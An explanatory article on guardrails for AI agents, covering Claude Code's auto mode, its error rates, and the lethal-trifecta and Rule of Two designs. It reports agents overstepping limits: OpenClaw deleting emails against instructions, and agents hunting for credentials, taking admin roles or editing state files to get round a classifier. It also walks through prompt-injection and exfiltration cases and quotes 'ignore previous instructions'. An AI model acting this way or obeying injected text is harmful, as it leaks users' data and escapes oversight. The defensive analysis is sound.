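# Heuristic and formal guardrails for AI agents: why defences are layered and why capability limits come before content checks

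## What is a guardrail for an AI agent, and what makes one heuristic or formal?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, such as a web search or an email client, and using each result to choose its next step. A guardrail is a control, usually outside the model, that checks or limits what the agent reads and does. Agents now work in people's mailboxes, files and company databases, often on text that strangers wrote, and one wrong action can leak or destroy private data. Some guardrails check whether a piece of text or a proposed action looks dangerous. Others restrict what the agent can reach, whatever it has read. Developers and researchers disagree about how much to rely on each kind.

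### The agent loop

For years people used the word "agent" for many different things. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on defining an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. This definition fits most current products.

The hypothetical Email-Bot in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security guideline for developers, illustrates the loop. The bot summarises unread mail, reads older messages for context and sends replies. Suppose it also has a web-search tool, so that it can check a train time before answering, and its owner types "answer anything urgent".

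The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it text and carries out its requests. It first assembles one long text, which developers call the context, containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the owner's request. The model produces a tool call from this text, which is a structured request such as "read the inbox, unread messages only". The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the harness fetches the messages and adds them to the end of the context. The model then runs again on the longer context and produces another call, perhaps to search the web, and after that a call to send an email with a given recipient and body. The loop stops when the model produces a plain answer for the owner instead of a tool call.

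Each tool's output therefore shapes every later step, and *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of an agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which bring information in (reading the inbox), and execution tools, which change something outside the agent (sending a reply). Many agents also have a memory that lasts from one session to the next, so text from Monday can influence an action on Friday.

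The model only produces text, so any effect it has on the world passes through the harness. A developer can place a guardrail on the text coming in, on the tool calls going out, or on the list of tools the harness offers.

### Why instructions and data mix

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a model receives its developer's instructions, the user's words, fetched web pages and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Tags in the stream mark which text came from the user and which from a tool. Developers intend text from a tool to inform the agent but never to command it. Ye and colleagues measured the internal states of several models and found that style outweighs the tags. Text that sounds like a user's request registers inside the model as a user's request, even when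 it came from a web page.

Older software had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and a careless application runs it. Programmers now largely prevent this by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no equivalent way to separate the two, because a model only predicts the next token, whatever text it is given. One example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may treat that sentence as an order.

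This is prompt injection, in which text in content the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early account of the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text where the application is likely to retrieve it, without interacting with the application directly. They showed that such attacks worked against real products, including Bing's chat. In direct injection, as Kim and colleagues use the term, the attacker controls part of the user's own input, such as a passage the user copies in from elsewhere.

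An email assistant is unusually exposed to indirect prompt injection because anyone who knows the address can send it text. In Meta's scenario, a spam message contains instructions for the assistant to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration, and here the attacker does it through the assistant's own send tool.

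### Two sources of danger

Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, connected an autonomous assistant called OpenClaw to a personal inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue had first tried the assistant on a small test mailbox, and that the real one was too large for the same prompts to keep working.

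Yue's instruction was text in the model's context, and the model failed to act on it. If the harness had instead enforced it by holding every delete command until Yue pressed a button, the model could not have skipped it. Many product descriptions still blur this difference by calling a sentence in a prompt a safeguard.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides such accidents into overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Claude Code is its programming agent. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. One such agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, such as when it takes a shared resource for a disposable test copy. The company's log of real incidents includes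 an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Prompt injection is a separate category, as is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. A guardrail that blocks an action works the same way whichever of these four causes is behind it.

One rule can thus guard against both attacks and accidents. Hong and colleagues mention a company policy that refunds above $50 need approval. An agent can breach that policy because of an injected command or its own confusion, and a check on the refund tool stops the unapproved refund in either case.

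The source of the danger matters, though, when judging how well a guardrail works. A developer can use past sessions to estimate how often accidents happen, but an attacker looks for whatever the guardrail misses. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, names accidental damage and prompt injection as the two problems to solve, and worries more about injection. Computer security went through the same shift in concern, from accidents to attacks, half a century ago. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, found that the controls in commercial machines existed only to contain accidents, because their designers had dismissed the possibility that a user would deliberately try to seize the system.

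### Five guardrails on one assistant

Take the spam message that asks for the contents of the inbox, and consider what could stop it.

The simplest guardrail is a text pattern. The harness searches each incoming email for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and drops any message that contains one. This check takes almost no compute, but David C warns against relying on it because an attacker can phrase the same command in endless other ways.

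A trained classifier is more flexible. Its developers collect many examples of injected and ordinary text and train a model, usually a small one, to score new text. The harness blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Meta's Prompt Guard is one such classifier. A classifier can recognise a rewording that resembles its training examples, but it can also flag a harmless newsletter written in the imperative.

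Another language model can act as judge. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model examines most risky tool calls before they run and decides whether the user authorised them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds the agent's explanations and everything the tools returned, so that hostile text in a web page does not reach the judge directly. In the email assistant's case, such a judge would receive the request "answer anything urgent" followed by a call that sends forty private messages to an unknown address, and could block the call because it does not match the request. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that this arrangement would be standard on most of its plans.

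Pattern, classifier and judge are all content checks: each reads a text or a proposed action and estimates whether it is dangerous.

A precondition on a tool call, by contrast, is checked in code before the tool runs. For the send tool, a few lines of code in the harness compare the recipient with the owner's address book and, if the address is missing, hold the message until the owner approves it. The code does not assess whether the email is suspicious. Meta suggests this arrangement for Email-Bot, with sending limited to trusted recipients or to drafts that a human has reviewed. Hong and colleagues describe a similar check for an airline's agent, in which code verifies that a ticket belongs to the requesting user before the agent cancels it.

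Finally, the developer can remove the capability. An assistant without a send tool writes drafts, and its owner sends them. A hostile email may still spoil a draft, but the assistant has no tool for mailing anything to the attacker.

The recipient check and the missing tool are structural controls, which limit what the agent can reach or do and don't depend on judging content. Instead of removing a tool permanently, a developer can use a capability gate, which allows, refuses or holds an action depending on which capabilities come together in a session. The best-known combination that such gates address is what Willison named the lethal trifecta, in which one agent has private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

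### Deterministic is not the same as formal

A deterministic check gives the same verdict every time it receives the same input, so engineers can reproduce a failure and test a repair. It can still be unreliable, because it may give the same wrong verdict every time. A text pattern that blocks only the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will always let through "please disregard what you were told earlier". The pattern is meant to catch emails that are attacks, and the presence of a phrase is only a rough sign of one.

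Such a check is a heuristic guardrail. Its designer hopes it will usually be right about the property it should detect, but it comes with no guarantee. A trained classifier is also heuristic, even when fixed settings make its scores repeatable, and so is a model acting as judge. A formal guardrail enforces a precisely stated rule and guarantees that the rule won't be broken as long as its stated assumptions hold. Hong and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in different terms. They call guardrails that rely on a model's judgement neural and inductive, because the model generalises from examples, and they call those that reason from explicit rules symbolic and deductive.

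Whether a check counts as formal depends on the property it is meant to guarantee as much as on the code. The text pattern guarantees that no email with that exact phrase reaches the model, but this is not useful in itself. The recipient check provides a much more useful guarantee, that no email goes to an address outside the address book without the owner's approval. It still does not guarantee what the owner really wants, which is to keep private information from the wrong people. The assistant could send one client's contract to another client without breaking the rule, if both are in the address book. The rule also would not block a reply that quotes a false bank account number from a forged invoice. Kim and colleagues list that kind of attack, which uses malicious data and no hidden command, as a separate category.

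The assumptions need the same scrutiny. The recipient check depends on at least three facts about the system:

- The agent cannot add entries to the address book. If it can, an injected instruction adds the attacker first and sends the mail second.
- Every outgoing message passes through the check. A web-search tool that can open any address may break this assumption, because the agent can write private text into the web address itself, and the attacker's server will record the request.
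- The code does what its author intended, including with odd capital letters, copied-in recipients and forwarding rules.

The guarantee is still useful because, if the assumptions hold, no wording in an email can make the agent message a stranger without the owner's approval. No content check can guarantee this. But owners who approve every request without reading it will still leak data, and Meta lists this as one way a design that follows its guideline can fail.

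Some systems combine the two kinds and are easy to misclassify. Hong and colleagues describe tools in which a language model writes the rules and ordinary code enforces them. The enforcement is exact and deterministic, but whether the rules express what the owner needs depends on how well the model wrote them, so the system as a whole is still heuristic with respect to that need.

### Two ways of being wrong

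Heuristic guardrails make two kinds of error, and researchers report a rate for each. The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous cases that a check lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks.

Suppose the assistant's owner receives 2,020 emails in a month. Twenty contain an injection and 2,000 are harmless. A classifier flags 18 of the twenty attacks and 40 of the harmless messages:

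- false-negative rate = 2 / 20 = 10%
- false-positive rate = 40 / 2,000 = 2%

The two rates have different denominators. The classifier wrongly blocked only one harmless email in fifty, but 40 of its 58 alarms (69%) were false. Harmless emails outnumber attacks by a hundred to one, so even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than real detections. An owner who has to check every alarm may soon start ignoring them.

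If the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier might catch 19 attacks and miss one, a false-negative rate of 5%, but flag 200 harmless emails, a false-positive rate of 10%. Anthropic notes that the two rates trade off against each other in practice, and for that reason its own judge works in two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, then a slower review checks whatever the filter flagged.

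A miss rate describes only the sample used to measure it. The twenty attacks in the example are fixed, but a real attacker can rewrite a message until it passes, and the 10% figure does not show how long that would take. The rate also does not measure damage, because a missed email counts as one false negative whether it causes an embarrassing reply or empties the mailbox.

The same terms can describe a drawback of formal guardrails. The recipient check applies its own rule without error while its assumptions hold, but it may still make many errors when judged by what the owner wants. If 15 of the month's 100 legitimate replies go to people outside the address book, the check interrupts 15% of legitimate replies.

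### Older principles behind the newer controls

Computer-security researchers worked out most of the reasoning behind structural controls in the 1970s and 1980s, for machines that many users shared. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. For example, an assistant that only summarises mail should not be able to delete it. The principle was meant to limit damage from accidents and errors as well as from attacks, so it suits both of the dangers that agents pose.

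Complete mediation means checking authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown. For an agent, this covers every relevant action, whether reading, searching, sending or running code. It also means being suspicious of any system that reuses the result of an earlier check to save time. If the harness verifies the recipient when the assistant drafts an email but not when it sends it, the harness will miss any change of recipient in between. A related principle from the same period is to refuse access unless it has been permitted. The address book follows this principle because it blocks any recipient it doesn't list, whereas the list of forbidden phrases allows any phrase it doesn't list.

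Anderson's Air Force study described a component that could enforce such rules. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for its builders to analyse and test completely. One commercial operating system of the day had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to meet the last requirement. A twenty-line recipient check can meet it, but a language model with billions of learned parameters cannot, however well it performs as a judge, because no one can test it on all the text it might encounter.

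Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor depends on the system having correctly identified its users, on the building and communication lines being secure, and on the hardware working. He also observed that when hired attackers fail to break into a system, its security remains unknown.

A list of permissions has a further weakness. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with a nearly true story about a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and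 let it overwrite the bills.

Every check had worked as designed. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it, which it could not keep apart. As a result, it used its own licence to carry out a user's request. Hardy's remedy was a capability, in the narrow technical sense of an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user who held no token for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write there.

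The email assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has its owner's authority to read and send email, and it takes in text from anyone. A monitor that checks only whether the assistant may send email will allow a message no matter who prompted it. A programmer could repair the compiler by making it specify which authority it was using at each step. David C doubts that a comparable repair exists for language models, which receive the owner's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream, and calls them "inherently confusable". On that view, designers should put most of their effort into deterministic limits on the system's actions, and should assume that a successful injection lets the attacker directly use every tool the agent has. With an unrestricted email assistant, the attacker could read the whole mailbox and write to anyone in the owner's name.

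## How well do content checks work, and why are they not enough alone?

### Text patterns and harmless twins

Matching text patterns takes less computation than other content checks, and it works well against some commands. On a Unix computer, `rm -rf /` deletes every file it can. Hardly anyone has a good reason to run it, so a pattern that blocks it prevents real damage and rarely interrupts legitimate work. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) calls such threats lexical because the danger lies in a fixed piece of text.

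Many other dangerous commands look like harmless ones. An engineer may run `kubectl get secret`, which retrieves a password or key stored on a cluster of servers, to find out why a program can't log in. A hijacked agent can run the identical command to steal the password. The line that installs a popular software package looks much like the line that installs an impostor with a similar name, because the hostile code is inside the package. A list of approved destinations doesn't solve the problem either. An agent may use its company's approved storage service to upload a finished program, or to upload a file of passwords to a location the attacker controls on that service. Yang calls these threats semantic, because whether to allow a command depends on its purpose, content or destination. A pattern broad enough to catch the harmful commands also blocks the harmless ones that look like them.

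Yang tested whether more careful rule-writing would solve the problem. An initial set of 170 rules gave the right verdict (allow, warn, hold for review or block) on about 95% of 630 actions of a familiar kind, but on only 48% of a separate collection of 189 realistic actions, many of them twins. In that collection, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. Yang then wrote more rules by hand, using examples of the same threats, but accuracy on held-out actions rose only to 56%. Scores improved where a danger has a recognisable signature, as with cloud credentials (from 40% to 70%), but did not change for database commands (29%), package installation (50%) or monitoring commands (59%). Strong model judges from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 84% to 85% on the 189-action collection, and one of them reached 86% on the database commands.

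These figures come from one researcher's test of their own system. The collection is small, with eight categories averaging fewer than 24 actions each, so a single verdict can move a category's score by four points or more. The argument from twins is more reliable than these figures. If two commands are identical, no check that reads only the command can tell them apart, whether it uses a pattern or a language model. A model judge does better when the twins differ in a way that takes interpretation, such as an odd destination, or when it also receives the user's request.

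Rewording also gets past patterns for commands, as it does past email filters. Anthropic warns of this in its Claude Code documentation. A user can add a rule that requires human approval for any command beginning with `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. If the agent writes `git -C <dir> push`, the rule does not apply and the upload happens. Rules that grant permission can allow too much, since even a narrow approval for one script can let through a destructive option that the user never considered. Yang's system first rewrites disguised commands into a standard form. This step halved the miss rate for obfuscated attacks in an earlier test, but it can only undo the kinds of disguise that its author anticipated.

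Patterns are still useful alongside a model. When Yang let a model judge overrule the 170 rules, but only when it was confident and only to make the decision more cautious, the miss rate on the 630 familiar actions fell from 6.1% to 0.9% and the false-positive rate stayed at 2.1%. Claude Code also applies fixed rules before its model-based check. An administrator can list commands that must never run, and the harness refuses them before the model receives anything.

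### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode provides the strongest case for model-based checks. Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer and can execute most commands the programmer could. It originally asked for approval before each risky step, but users approved nearly every request, so Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to take over most of these decisions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode by default on every plan.

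Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers:

- **Tools that only read.** The agent can open files and search them without any review. The same tier covers narrow commands that the user has approved in advance. The harness suspends any advance approval broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as permission to run every Python script.
- **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run without review. Programmers normally keep a project under version control, which records each change, so they can inspect an edit afterwards and undo it.
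- **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and the launching of helper agents all go to an action classifier, which is itself a language model.

A separate probe scans each web page, file or command output for text that looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, before the harness passes the content on. If the probe finds such text, it leaves it in place and adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should return to what the user asked for. The warning is only text in the agent's context, so it works only if the agent follows it.

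The action classifier checks the agent's outgoing actions. Its quick first stage gives only a yes or no on whether to block an action. If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the same model rereads the same material with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the system rarely uses the longer reasoning.

The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, including destroying data, switching off logs, running code from unknown sources and sending internal data outside. It must judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the classifier should examine the script, whereas a text pattern would find only a harmless-looking command to run it. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the specific action. A request to force-push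 a named branch, which overwrites the shared copy of its history, authorises that step, but a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

The harness keeps tool output from the classifier because hostile text can enter through it. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations, because the agent could argue the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. When Anthropic's engineers included both the explanations and the tool output, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When they withheld the user's messages along with the explanations and tool output, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

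A classifier that does not see tool output lacks evidence for judging some actions. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. By August 2026 Anthropic had begun to supply the classifier with selected facts, such as whether the destination of an upload is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

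When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### What the first error rates show

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for both stages together:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Exfiltration attempts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
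|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear an action that the first stage flagged, but it cannot catch one that the first stage let through, so it reduces false alarms and increases misses. Anthropic accepted nearly three times as many missed overeager actions to cut false alarms to about one-twentieth of their previous level.

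The three columns rest on different kinds of samples. The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's employees, who may work differently from other users. The 52 overeager actions are real, but 17% of 52 is only about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out damage that nobody noticed. The exfiltration attempts are numerous, but Anthropic generated them for the test.

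In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

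Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weak point in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for server-administration tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded what the user had authorised. They attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and do not regard the two results as contradictory. Their requests were deliberately ambiguous, and ordinary work contains far fewer such requests.

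Part of the 81% arose because the classifier never received 93 of the 253 actions, which were edits inside the project folder. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. This is a failure of complete mediation. The classifier also performed poorly on the 160 actions it did receive, missing 70% of the dangerous ones and blocking 32% of the harmless ones. The test dates from April 2026 and does not measure the later improvements.

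### The August tests

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spend two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Apollo then showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo kept a second set of attacks secret for the retest. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

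The results on the secret set are good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had been shown. The combined figure of 7% is weaker evidence, since it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic also cautions that this figure does not apply to real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The before-and-after comparison also used a fixed collection of attacks, so an attacker who studied the strengthened classifier and wrote new attacks for it might succeed more than 7% of the time.

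The second tester, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection using 72 scenarios with hostile content designed to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. It ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a comparable automatic review. With that review switched on and GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of the review shortly afterwards.

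Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but even if every attempt were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Ten runs of one scenario are not really independent, and counting each scenario only once raises that upper limit to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also refined its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adjusted them to defeat the newer models or auto mode.

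The result is also weak evidence of how well the classifier works. When Anthropic's latest models ran the same scenarios with auto mode off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, leaving the probe and the classifier almost nothing to stop. The test supports confidence in the whole product against attacks of this type, but measuring the classifier's own contribution would require attacks that regularly get past the model.

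### An attacker can try again

A miss rate describes one attempt, but an attacker can make many. If a check misses a fraction *p* of attacks and the attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same formula gives these chances for other cases:

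| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 52% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a check misses a tenth as many attacks, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get one through. That is an obstacle if each attempt is expensive or likely to expose the attacker. But an email costs almost nothing to send, and the attacker can spread a thousand attempts across a thousand assistants. Auto mode's limit of twenty refusals stops a hijacked agent from trying endlessly within one session, but does not stop the attacker from reaching other sessions or other people.

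Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. A message that failed once will probably fail again, so an attacker who keeps resending it does worse than the formula predicts, while one who learns from each failure does better. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. The formula predicts just under 10%, so it overstates the risk here, but the extra attempts still made the attacker about fifty times as likely to succeed.

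Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which can overstate how well it would withstand attacks designed to break it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported success rates near zero. This is a reason to give less weight to auto mode's results against fixed attacks, although the paper did not test auto mode itself.

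The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger repeatedly got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in auto mode, though in a small number of trials. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, it said that auto mode offers convenience and a best-effort check, "not a security guarantee". Anthropic's documentation also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

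Some attacks look legitimate to a content check. In February 2026, in an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted it in, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt. Anthropic explains that its model-based defences compare the agent's actions with what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user.

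By August the company had added a rule that the classifier should refuse exfiltration even if the user requests it. The rule addresses this gap, but the classifier must still recognise the exfiltration. Anthropic concludes from such cases that model-based protection is not enough on its own.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Attackers exploit the miss rate. In ordinary work, where dangerous actions are rare, the false-positive rate causes more trouble. Suppose that an agent makes 100,000 tool calls and ten of them are dangerous. With the March error rates for both stages, and the 17% miss rate for overeager actions:

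- dangerous actions blocked = 10 × 0.83, or about 8
- harmless actions blocked = 99,990 × 0.004, or about 400

The classifier wrongly blocks just one harmless call in 250, yet only about 2% of its blocks are justified. The first stage alone would catch about nine of the ten dangerous actions, but it would also raise roughly 8,500 false alarms. Anthropic uses a second stage to reduce those false alarms, even though it increases the miss rate.

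Auto mode sends most refusals back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. A false alarm then leads to one retry, and users don't have to examine all 400. The same error rates would be much harder to tolerate if the system stopped work and called a human after every refusal.

A count of refusals does not show how many of them prevented harm. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included at least one refusal, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. It may be, but at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of only 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken refusal.

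### Attacks and accidents need different standards

Anthropic's August announcement also reported that auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid human testers did. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison, who coined the phrase "lethal trifecta", replied the day after the announcement. He accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved prompt injection.

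Willison's counterexample is a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command is the attacker's program, and it sends out all the data it can reach. Programmers often have to fetch files before a test, so the command fits a request to run the tests, and the hostile behaviour is inside a program that the classifier may never have read. Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and decided to work instead on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios cannot cover every way of disguising a harmful step as a normal one, so its results do not refute his objection.

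The argument applies much less to accidents, because an agent that misreads a request is not searching for whatever the classifier overlooks. If the ten dangerous calls in the earlier example are all honest mistakes or overeager steps, auto mode cuts the number that run from ten to about two, and it should do about as well next month if the work stays similar. A check with a 17% miss rate therefore prevents most accidents, even though it is poor protection against someone who can try a hundred times. The main qualification is that an agent whose usual method fails may look for another, as Ji and colleagues observed, and can stumble on a route that the classifier doesn't review.

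Anthropic describes three accidents that auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand server workloads and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone had asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A fixed rule in ordinary software could have stopped some of these if someone had thought to write it, but auto mode's classifier didn't need a rule for each particular case.

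Customer data supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

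The benefit of auto mode therefore depends on what it replaces. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off every check, and "arguably a regression" for those who read each request carefully. For high-stakes changes to production systems, the company still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves.

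## How does a gate on the "lethal trifecta" decide what an agent may do?

A capability gate decides based only on which capabilities are combined in one session, so the wording of an attacker's message does not affect the decision. Unlike a content check, the gate does not have to recognise an attack.

### The argument from three capabilities

The best-known rule for such gates comes from a warning to users. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advised against giving one agent all of the following:

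- access to private data, such as a mailbox or a company's files
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data to the attacker

Willison's trifecta has three legs: the agent reads strangers' text, has access to private data, and has an outgoing channel. He argues that an attacker needs all three to steal data. If the agent never reads strangers' text, the attacker cannot instruct it. If it has no private data, it has nothing to send. If it has no outgoing channel, the data stays where it is even if the agent obeys the attacker completely. Removing any one leg therefore prevents the theft, and nobody has to work out whether a particular email is hostile.

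Repeated attempts help an attacker get past a content check, but they don't help against an agent with no outgoing channel, because new wording can change what the model tries to do but cannot create a channel to leak data through.

The argument covers only data theft, and it assumes that someone has identified every leg correctly. External communication is the hardest to identify. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, and any link the agent displays for the user to click, because the web address can contain stolen text. One connector can supply all three legs. With GitHub's official connector, an agent could read private code repositories, publish proposed code changes, and read public issue reports, which anyone can file.

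Willison lists seventeen products in which this kind of theft had worked, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. In later posts on the trifecta, Willison says that this route is generally the easiest of the three legs to remove. The email assistant, for example, can do most of its job by writing drafts instead of sending messages, but very little of it without reading the owner's mail.

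In September 2025 The Economist suggested that AI engineers should deal with unreliable models as Victorian builders dealt with unreliable iron, by building in redundancy. Willison thought this was the wrong approach for security, where an attacker, unlike a flaw in iron, will search for and find the 1% of cases that get through.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, a guideline from October 2025, extends the lethal trifecta beyond data theft. It is named after a 2019 rule for programmers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The original rule, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, lets a piece of code combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

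Meta's version gives an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file, placing an order or editing a setting. This makes property C wider than Willison's third leg. If a stranger uses an email to trick the assistant into emptying the mailbox, the stranger has stolen nothing, so the trifecta does not cover the attack. The Rule of Two does, because the assistant read untrusted text, had access to a private mailbox and could delete from it. Property B is also wider than Willison's private-data leg, because it includes systems that matter for other reasons, such as the servers that run a company's products.

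Meta gives an example of an agent for each permitted pair:

| Properties kept | Meta's example | How the design restricts the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A public travel assistant that searches the web and holds the traveller's private details | A person confirms every booking or payment. The assistant opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned, and none that it composed itself. |
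| A and C | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | The browser runs in isolation with no saved logins. The assistant receives little private information beyond the user's prompt. |
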